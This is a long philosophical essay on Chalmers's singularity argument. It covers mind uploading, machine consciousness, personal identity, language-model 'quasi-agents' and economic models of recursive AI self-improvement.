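Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice an intelligence explosion. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and people outside an outward one might interact with it briefly or die suddenly. He thought the inhabitants would probably notice too, since some processes would run at the old speed for comparison, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. He is probably right about the inhabitants, because Hutter's result depends on speeding up everything equally. But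 Hutter's point about the view from outside is a problem for Chalmers's plan to have people study machines in a simulated world before letting them out, because they could do that only while the machines were slow and simple enough to follow.

Hutter also doubted that the values people chose would last. He argued that programs that sought more computing power would get more of it and spread while the others died out, until most of the population was competing for resources. Chalmers called Hutter's remarks on social consequences well taken but did not answer this one. A machine that cared about people would also have reason to gather resources, so competition need not eliminate it. But it would be at a disadvantage if looking after people used resources that its rivals could save.

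Murray Shanahan thought that a mind beyond ours might have no interest in this competition. His *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), named after the Zen term for awakening, distinguished kinds of mind by how they handle the difference between appearance and reality. A pre-reflective mind understands that things may not be as they seem, and so can investigate the world. A reflective mind also wonders, like Descartes, whether everything might be an illusion except its own thinking. It then sees itself as a subject cut off from the world, and gets stuck on questions such as what consciousness is and whether a person survives uploading. A post-reflective mind has worked through these questions and stopped asking them, because it no longer believes in a sharp division between itself and everything else. Shanahan found the idea in Wittgenstein's later work and in Buddhist philosophy, but he thought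 evolution had made it nearly impossible for humans to live that way.

A machine might find it easier to give up the idea of a lasting self. Shanahan imagined a society of AIs that would have little use for that idea because they regularly split into several minds and merge again, staying separate just long enough to complete a train of thought. He saw no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to reproduce or improve itself, so if every AI+ were of this kind, there would be no AI++. This would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, though Shanahan added that machines might pass the AI+ stage before becoming post-reflective.

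Shanahan's suggestion is closer to Kant than to Hume, because it implies that a sufficiently sophisticated mind will tend to lose certain desires. Its weak step is the inference from having no self to having no reason to build successors. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips could be indifferent to its own survival and still build a better paperclip-maker. Losing its self-concern also would not make a machine care about us.

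Chalmers joked about dualist superintelligences, but he also guessed, more seriously, that minds far beyond ours would have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated. He thought these insights might be the best hope of progress on the problem of consciousness.

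## Uploading, consciousness and survival

In the last part of the 2010 article, Chalmers considers what place people would have in a world of superintelligent machines. He sees four possible futures: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is obviously bad from a self-interested point of view. He compares isolation, in which people have little or nothing to do with the machines, to a culture closing its eyes to progress elsewhere. Because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster, people who lived among them as inferiors might be unable to take part in anything, and their lives could lose much of their significance. Machines that cared above all about human happiness would make this future more attractive, but he would still rather be their equal.

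Chalmers's case against inferiority is weak, since most people already live among others far more able than themselves and do not find life pointless. Anyone content with inferiority does not need integration, the option of joining the machines, which he had already chosen in his talk.

Chalmers thinks integration would eventually require uploading, because nobody who kept any brain tissue could match the machines' speed and capacity. He describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, the method he had recommended at the Summit, tiny robots attach themselves to the neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place. Nondestructive uploading would require a scanner that could record a living brain in fine detail without harming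 it, and no such scanner was in sight in 2010.

Before agreeing to any form of uploading, a person would want to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

The hard problem arises for uploads as it does for brains, and no instrument detects consciousness. Chalmers illustrates the problem with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. In the same way, a complete physical description of an upload would not settle whether it had experiences.

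Biological theorists, among whom Chalmers counts Searle and Block, hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on a system's organisation, not its material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons. Since he knows of no relevant difference in principle between them, he thinks we should assume by default that both can be conscious.

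His main argument concerns a functional isomorph of a brain, a system in which every neuron has a computational counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Such a system is possible only if computers can reproduce what neurons do, which he assumes. In commentaries published in 2012, Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, and Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require running the history of the universe again. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include the adaptation, and that an upload, like any emulation, need only be close enough to do what the person might have done.

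Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons with silicon duplicates one at a time. Each duplicate does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes, including what she says about her experiences. Chalmers sees three things that could happen to her consciousness.

The patient's consciousness might vanish all at once, when the surgeons replace one particular component. But they could replace that component in ten smaller parts. Her consciousness would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish with one of the parts, which the surgeons could divide again. If it never faded, replacing a single neuron or something even smaller would eventually make the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.

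Her consciousness might fade instead. At some stage she would have only part of her old experience, perhaps sight without hearing, or vision in black and white. She would still praise the colours of a sunset, and she would probably believe what she said. She would be conscious and her mind would work normally, yet she would be drastically mistaken about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her consciousness would stay the same throughout and that the finished upload would have it.

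Bostrom had suggested that consciousness has a quantity as well as a quality, so it could dwindle while seeming the same. Chalmers answers by asking how much information the person's experience contains, for example in her visual field. If the information dwindles with the quantity, the experience fades. If the information stays constant until the quantity reaches zero, it vanishes all at once.

The argument depends on how implausible it is that someone could be so wrong about her own mind. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so such a mistake is possible, but their brains are malfunctioning and the half-replaced brain is not. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can still accept that the patient is mistaken. The surgeons chose parts that would leave her reports unchanged, so those reports are no evidence about what she experiences. Chalmers conceded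 in 2012 that fading is strange but not logically impossible.

With a related argument, "dancing qualia", Chalmers tries to show that the upload's experiences would also be of the same kind as the original person's. He imagines a switch that connects a person's brain either to one of its own circuits or to a silicon duplicate. If the duplicate produced different experiences, flipping the switch would make the colours she sees change back and forth without her noticing. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects. On his view, a simulated brain could be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

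Chalmers also predicts that most people would come to accept that uploads are conscious once they had friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behaved normally. Calling these people zombies would then seem to them like calling people of another ethnicity zombies. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it whether or not it was true.

### How a dualist can believe in conscious machines

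Chalmers is a property dualist: he thinks consciousness involves fundamental properties over and above the physical ones. Readers were often puzzled that a dualist could believe in conscious computers. He replies that the question of which physical systems have consciousness is separate from the question of whether consciousness is identical to anything physical. A dualist can hold that consciousness accompanies a certain organisation wherever it occurs, in neurons or in silicon. Chalmers finds it hard to see why limiting consciousness to creatures with our biology would be more in the spirit of dualism. In 2012 he was pleased to find that Kurzweil also combined property dualism with a belief in conscious computers.

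Dennett liked the arguments about fading and dancing qualia, and asked why they had not converted Chalmers to the kind of materialism on which the physical facts fully explain consciousness. Chalmers answered that the arguments show only that if a brain is conscious, its silicon duplicate is conscious too. They leave open whether the physical facts fully explain that consciousness, though a person's answer will be the same for the brain and the duplicate.

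Chalmers is right about that, since a comparison cannot show that either side is free of mystery. Dennett also offered seven psychological reasons for Chalmers's resistance, among them faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers called these hopeless because so many others, including reductionists such as Steven Pinker, share his reasons. He apologised for failing to cite Dennett's "Where Am I?", a 1978 story that had influenced his discussion of uploading.

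Richard Brown, who had blogged about the New York talk, raised a subtler problem about simulated worlds and zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious people that lack consciousness. Chalmers's best-known argument against materialism relies on zombies being possible. Brown supposed that consciousness is biological, so a perfect simulation of a person would not be conscious. He argued that if the simulated world copied our physics perfectly, the simulated person would be a zombie. A materialist could then accept that zombies are possible.

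Chalmers objected that the simulated person would duplicate only the workings of the original. A simulated brain is made of silicon, even if it seems to others in the simulation to be made of neurons. He compared this to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet from the philosophy of language, where a liquid that looks and behaves like water is a different substance. Brown's case is therefore not a zombie in the sense that threatens materialism. In a 1990 piece, Chalmers had imagined simulated creatures whose minds ran on a separate program from their world. They would find no brains in their heads and would become dualists. Brown noted that they would do so even if they had no experiences, and Chalmers agreed that this sort of dualism need not involve consciousness.

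### Whether the upload would be you

A conscious upload of someone might still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. The same organisation is therefore enough for the same kind of consciousness but not for being the same person.

Philosophers disagree about what is enough for a person to survive. On biological theories, a person survives only if the brain or the organism does. On psychological theories, survival depends on memories and other mental states that carry on from earlier ones in the right way. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers leans towards a psychological view but says the whole subject puzzles him, and he offers one argument on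 each side. He acknowledges that he is mostly extending Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses teletransportation, the copying of a person into new matter somewhere else.

The argument against survival starts from nondestructive uploading. Yesterday a machine scanned Dave and made an upload, DigiDave, while the man in the scanner, BioDave, walked away unharmed. BioDave naturally thinks that he is Dave, and that he is entitled to Dave's house and friends. The argument runs:

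1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

A closest-continuer theorist can reject the second premise. While BioDave is alive, he is Dave's closest continuer, but if the scan kills him, DigiDave is. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. Denying the first premise is harder to defend. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so if DigiDave were Dave, both would be, and they would be one person despite now having different bodies and different thoughts.

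Chalmers thinks the best reply treats the case as fission. Suppose surgeons separated the two halves of a brain and put them into different bodies, and both went on working well. Parfit suggested that the original person would be identical to neither of the resulting people but would stand in a relation to both that matters as much as identity does. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. This makes destructive uploading look much better, but it leaves open which of the two would own Dave's property when both exist.

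The argument for survival starts with a case in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that works in the same way. After 100 months none of the original brain is left, and the resulting system is called Dave₁₀₀.

1. After each month's operation, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

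The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that one small operation killed Dave. The surgeons could make the steps as small as a single neuron, and neurons die in everybody's brain all the time.

The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees and that the operations kill Dave little by little. Chalmers replies that we would then have to worry about the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains. He adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is there.

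The argument so far supports only slow uploading. Chalmers extends it by shortening the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds, until a machine replaces the whole brain at once. It is hard to see why any of these changes should matter, so if Dave survives the slow version, he seems to survive the instant one. This extension is the weakest part of the argument, because the strongest reason for thinking that Dave survives is the continuity of his consciousness, and Chalmers himself notes that this continuity is less secure once the machine replaces large parts of the brain in a moment.

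A pessimist can say that the person survives because of the in-between stages. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, most people call the result the same ship, but a copy built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, though he hesitates to apply the example to people, because whether it is the same ship may be only a matter of words.

Since the two arguments reach opposite conclusions about instant destructive uploading, at least one must fail, and Chalmers does not know which. He is inclined to think he would survive the procedure, but he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body. He also thinks he could survive enhancement, even to an entirely different mental architecture, if engineers overhauled his mind one component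 at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

### Frozen brains and records

People who die before anyone invents uploading might have their brains frozen. Chalmers did not know whether freezing keeps enough information to reconstruct a mind. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a later survey in which answers varied widely. The median estimate of the chance of getting memories out of a cryopreserved brain was about 40 per cent, as was the median for emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue.

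Chalmers told the Summit audience that a superintelligence might rebuild dead people from records. In the article he adds that an upload reconstructed from his own records would match an identical twin just as well, so it seems more like a new twin waking up than like either of them. Even if the machine used his scans and not the twin's, it is hard to believe that choosing between two identical sets decides who wakes up.

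Our successors might not choose to reconstruct us. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank to pay them, but he doubts that our financial system would still matter after an intelligence explosion. He plans instead to write about the singularity and uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

### Is there a fact about who survives?

On what Chalmers calls a further-fact view, someone could know everything about the bodies and minds of Dave and DigiDave at every moment and still not know whether Dave had survived. If this view is right, Chalmers thinks that an unbroken stream of consciousness is very probably enough for survival. He concludes that gradual uploading would then be fairly safe, but that it is unclear whether people would survive destructive uploading.

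On the opposing view, which Chalmers calls deflationary, later people are related to earlier ones in various physical, causal and psychological ways, and no deeper fact makes one of these relations survival. People are inclined to believe in a deep, all-important kind of survival, which he calls "Edenic" because we might have had it in the Garden of Eden. On this view, even waking up in the morning does not give us Edenic survival, so its absence is no special objection to uploading, which is then not much worse than waking up.

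Chalmers accepts further facts about consciousness, but he does not think this commits him to further facts about survival. He says he is certain that he is conscious, but not that he lasts through time in the Edenic sense. In 2010 he left open whether there are further facts about survival.

Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi, philosophers who doubted that anyone could survive uploading, argued in 2012 that it would make a person jump. Someone might be in Australia in a biological body at one moment and in an American computer the next, without passing through the places in between, and they held that objects do not behave like that. Chalmers replied that some do. He wrote that Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713, and that one can easily imagine a decree moving it in an instant. (The college actually moved from Saybrook in 1716, but this does not affect the example.)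 A database can also move from one computer to another without travelling through the points between.

The example answers the general claim about objects, but it does little to show that a person could make the same jump. Yale can move by decree because people can decide what counts as Yale. Chalmers had been cautious about the ship for a similar reason and should have been as cautious here. He did consider whether people might differ from universities by being fundamental parts of reality. But Corabi and Schneider meant their argument to work for materialists, who do not think that people are fundamental, and he saw no reason why the nonphysical selves that dualists believe in would have to move continuously.

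Corabi and Schneider also objected that gradual uploading must include a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. Chalmers replied that there is no such moment, because the new parts are connected to the old brain from the start. The person is 99 per cent biological, then 98 per cent, and so on, and changes location one neuron at a time. Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual uploading preserved someone's stream of consciousness, technicians could send it to two places. Chalmers answered that a spare copy with no effect on the brain would not be part of the person, and that two copies which both drove the brain would belong to a single system. If the procedure produced two independent people, it would be a case of fission, which raises the same difficulties without uploading.

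Barry Dainton, who had done most to develop the idea that a stream of consciousness makes someone the same person over time, thought Chalmers's position was inconsistent. If continuity of consciousness guarantees survival, there is no further fact to discover and nothing to deflate. Chalmers replied that he had meant only that the facts about a person at particular times leave the question of survival open, and that adding facts about the stream might settle it. But he was not sure they would, because it did not seem inconceivable that one self could replace another partway through a stream. In that case the stream would be a good guide to survival but would not guarantee it.

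Sleep is a problem for Dainton's view because a dreamless night interrupts the stream of consciousness. Dainton proposed that the person who falls asleep and the person who wakes are the same if their experiences *would* have belonged to one stream had consciousness continued overnight. On this account, gradual uploading preserves a person but destructive uploading does not, because it leaves nothing that could have continued the stream. Chalmers doubted the test because keeping someone awake might itself change who is there in the morning, so that one self could last through the night where there would otherwise have been two.

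By 2012 Chalmers had moved somewhat towards the deflationary view, and he found an extreme version of it more consistent than Parfit's. Parfit held that some relations between earlier and later selves still give us a reason for special concern. Chalmers suspected that we value those relations only because we take them as signs of Edenic survival, and that the reasons lose most of their force once we stop believing in it. Worrying about one's own future would then be irrational, or at best neither rational nor irrational. The psychologist Susan Blackmore had defended this position in a commentary called "She Won't Be Me". She denied that any lasting self connects today's person with tomorrow's, but pointed out that we can have other reasons to care about those later people, such as wanting them to finish our projects.

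Chalmers admitted that he could not give up concern for his own future, whatever the arguments. He wrote that if people came to feel the same concern for their uploads, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. This follows on the extreme view, since survival would then consist of nothing more than such concern. But it also means that people cannot use the arguments about Dave to decide whether to upload.

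These later positions reached fewer readers than the puzzles did. Chalmers reprinted the arguments about BioDave and gradual replacement in *Mind Uploading* (2014), a chapter in a collection on uploaded minds, but left out the discussion of further-fact and deflationary views.

### What other philosophers believe

In his 2010 article, Chalmers cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers he and David Bourget had carried out the year before through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. On personal identity, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey had no question on uploading, but it had one on teletransportation, where 38 per cent thought that the traveller survives and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. Supporters of psychological views chose survival by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters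 of biological views chose death by 70 per cent to 12. Supporters of further-fact views were more divided, with 33 per cent choosing survival and 47 per cent death.

The next survey, in 2020, included a question about uploading. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 27.5 per cent of those who answered thought that a person survives when a digital emulation replaces the brain, while 54.2 per cent thought that the person dies. More accepted survival in teletransportation, which produces a biological copy, with 35.2 per cent choosing survival and 40.1 per cent choosing death. Bourget and Chalmers warn that comparing the new figures with those from 2009 would be misleading, because the later survey covered many more departments and left out people who skipped a question.

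Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain only part of the opposition to uploading. When philosophers were asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 per cent accepted future AI systems and 26.8 per cent rejected them. Twice as many expected an uploaded person to die as rejected conscious AI. Many of those who expected death presumably thought that the upload might be conscious but would be somebody else. The uploading question did not distinguish replacing the brain neuron by neuron, the form of uploading that Chalmers trusts most, from replacing it all at once.

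### Conscious AI since 2023

The gradual-replacement argument applies only to copies of conscious brains. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing and are not copies of brains. Whether they are conscious therefore depends on which of their features matter for consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers compared the models of the time with the requirements of mainstream scientific theories of consciousness. He found three main things missing: recurrent processing, in which signals feed back through a network; a global workspace, which makes information available to the whole system at once; and unified agency, a stable set of goals behind everything the system does.

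He concluded that those models were somewhat unlikely to be conscious and put the probability below 10 per cent, but warned readers not to take the number too seriously. He thought engineers might well remove the obstacles within about a decade. According to *AI and Consciousness*, he gave about a 25 per cent chance that some AI would be conscious by then. He later co-wrote a paper with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others on identifying signs of consciousness in AI systems, which Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* called a rare bright spot in the field.

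The biological view still has prominent defenders. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, adding a global workspace to a language model would not make it conscious, and the surgeons in Chalmers's thought experiment, who replace a brain's neurons one at a time, would gradually end the patient's consciousness.

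Chalmers has since turned from whether language models are conscious to what people are talking to when they use one. At the start of a paper that Congdon (2025) discusses in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he mentions receiving hundreds of emails from people who had spent a long time in conversation with a model. In the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, Chalmers explains that today's models run on computers spread across the cloud, so users are not talking to a particular computer, and the old picture of AI as a single machine with a fixed identity no longer holds.

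Chalmers gives his answer in the abstract of Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a lecture he delivered on 7 May 2026. He argues that the systems we talk to are "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires of the kind people have. He identifies each quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware. A user who opens two chats with the same model is therefore talking to two quasi-agents. Chalmers compares them to the characters in *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories of work and home are surgically separated.

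This account makes a quasi-agent's identity depend on continuity of memory, much as psychological theories do for people. It raises an easier version of the puzzle about BioDave, because anyone who copies a conversation and continues both versions has carried out a fission. Congdon complains that Chalmers avoids the interesting problem by concentrating on the mechanics of these conversations and leaving out experience. The description is fair, but leaving out experience lets Chalmers say something definite about the systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

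Chalmers has also discussed consciousness with an AI agent. *Впервые в истории* ("For the first time in history"; Antipov 2026), a Russian news report from September, describes a debate on the subject by correspondence between a philosopher and an AI agent. The report's tags include Chalmers and Sammy Jankis, a character in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories.

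## The explosion argument since 2012

Chalmers's third premise, that machines above human level will soon lead to machines far above it, depends on the proportionality thesis, which his commentators did not examine. Philosophers later asked whether anybody had given good reasons to believe it. Economists working on AI turned the thesis into a question about research that people can try to answer with data. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) laid the groundwork for both.

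### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom separated the effort that goes into improving a machine from the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the machine's intelligence by one unit. The formula is nearly true by definition, so the argument is about how the two quantities change as the machine improves.

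If a machine twice as intelligent supplies twice as much design effort, and recalcitrance (the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom made the bolder assumption that a machine twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve by one more unit. He based this on the history of computing. If a team of constant size doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same work, so the work per unit halves.

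Now let the machine join the team. Set its intelligence *I* to 1 at the point where it contributes as much as the people do, and let *k* be the growth rate that gives one doubling in eighteen months:

dI/dt = k·(1 + I)·I

The 1 is the people's effort, the *I* beside it is the machine's, and the last *I* comes from the falling recalcitrance. People working alone would need eighteen months to double the machine's intelligence. With the machine's help, the doubling takes 7.5 months, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at eighteen months. Thorstad reports the same figures for Bostrom's model.

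Bostrom argued that the rise to superintelligence would very probably take a few years at most, and might take only days. He gave five reasons to expect that machine intelligence would be easy to improve (in his terms, that its "recalcitrance" would be low). Engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, for instance by simulating it more coarsely. They could also feed a system far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Today's programs might be only one insight away from superintelligence. And a system's general reasoning might become good enough to take over the work of improving it.

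### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and attacks only the claim about growth. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper (Thorstad 2022) and "undersupported" in the journal article that followed. The milder word fits better, because most of the article shows that the advocates have not made their case. But he also writes in the article that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is more than his arguments establish.

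Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis needs. A thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Twenty years would be far too slow for Bostrom but fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades and suggested a hundredfold rise as the target. Some of Thorstad's later objections therefore damage Bostrom's argument more than Chalmers's.

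Thorstad first objects that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and that rapid growth usually stops. He gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Under a famous 1960 model, it would reach infinity by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason not to extend a curve without knowing what drives it. But Chalmers proposed a mechanism, and the objection leaves open whether that mechanism works.

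Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the easy ones are caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry raised its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that ideas would get harder to find for machines too, even if they were better researchers, so a small loss at each step would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

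Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow everything. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits are a related obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. These limits will certainly stop growth at some point, as Chalmers agrees, but his argument needs only that they lie well above the human level. The physical objection is therefore weaker than the bottleneck objection, which could apply at any level.

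Last, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing brought at best linear gains in performance. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

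Ord's example of chess ratings shows that this objection depends on the scale. A steady gain in rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning, and neither description is the correct one. Thorstad can still fairly ask which scale the advocates mean, since Chalmers never named one.

Thorstad thinks that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes these difficulties. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only one point on the curve, and that this point favors the thesis because it comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. It is also unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything.

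Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons about emulation, text and hardware plausible but thinks they promise only limited gains. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has taken us only so far. He regards the reasons about a missing insight and a self-improving reasoner as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. He also rejects the assumption in Bostrom's model that the effort behind improvements in chips was constant.

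### A weaker hypothesis

Two replies concede part of this. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post announcing a joint paper, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini explains that he and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it, and survives most of the objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence about machine learning. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but rapid self-improvement credible.

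A weaker hypothesis does not establish Chalmers's conclusion, because a few years of very fast progress could be dangerous without producing AI++. Thorstad had not changed his position by October 2025, when he recorded an interview for *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety.

A reader of Kirk-Giannini's post questioned the strong version's assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. The reader pointed out that a chatbot needs exponentially more computing for each steady gain in accuracy, and that copies of one system all think alike. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different problems. He imagined cloning Ava, a talented engineer. A company that hires a thousand more engineers has to settle for less and less able ones, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn new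 things. The reader thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with no one to notice her blind spots.

Both are partly right, since copying Ava probably beats hiring at first, but the advantage probably shrinks as the copies multiply. The remaining question is how quickly it shrinks, which is represented by a term in the economists' equations.

### Returns to research

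The economists start from a model of innovation by Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that *A* doubles when engineers can get the same performance from half the computing. In Ord's notation, it grows like this:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, which is the reader's worry about Ava. The exponent β represents the fishing effect, and a larger β makes each new improvement harder. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the percentage gains shrink each year, as Thorstad expects.

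Now suppose AI systems do the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so *L* = *C*·*A*, where *C* is the computing power available. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, each percentage gain comes sooner than the last, and when λ is smaller, progress slows down. Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once, and the dividing line is *r* = 1. Researchers can estimate *r* from history, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing *r* times as fast.

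This is close to the proportionality thesis with time added. The machines' percentage gains over equal periods shrink if *r* is less than 1, but not if it is 1 or more. Even when the gains shrink, they never stop in this equation. Ord notes that the equation has no ceiling because of its simple form, so it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Thorstad's own example gives a different result on this test. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled in power about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. Each doubling did take more effort than the last, as he says. But if better chips had supplied the research effort themselves, in proportion to their power, that effort would have grown much faster than the effort required, and Moore's law would have sped up. Chips could not do the research, and factories take years to build, so this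 did not happen.

The same figures partly support Bostrom, who defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Over those decades the industry's effort rose eighteenfold while chip capacity rose about three-million-fold, so the effort per unit fell almost as steeply as he had assumed. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance increased follows only if intelligence rises by the same amount with every doubling of hardware. His criticism therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, which depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

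Estimates of *r* for AI are much nearer to 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of exactly 1, because it assumes that the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent on it have both tripled every year.

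The data could support other values of *r*. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times, when every stage of development is counted. If research effort triples each year, the low figure makes *r* about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. One estimate that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used has a 90 per cent interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The evidence slightly favours acceleration but does not rule out deceleration.

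Chan and colleagues worked out what values of 1.2 to 1.9 would mean if AI took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress. The pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. In an equation like the one above, the pace has risen tenfold once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed, so infinity would follow about two months later. Something the equation leaves out must slow progress before then. One candidate is the training of new models, which can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace, two years of progress would take only about ten weeks, less time than a single training run.

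Ord expects limits of this sort to give an explosion several phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research and accelerates while machines shorten the cycle from one system to the next. Once they cannot shorten it further, progress settles into fast but steady exponential growth, and finally it levels off. Chalmers's conclusion could be true on this account if the plateau is high enough.

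### Computers for experiments

AI research needs computers to test ideas, as well as people or machines to come up with them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it cannot, a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for their experiments to finish, and the intelligence explosion would stall.

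This is Thorstad's bottleneck, and it is serious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Whether experiments hold progress back depends on their size. If researchers can learn what they need from small trials, they can run many more as the software improves. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, but nobody knows how far this will work at the frontier.

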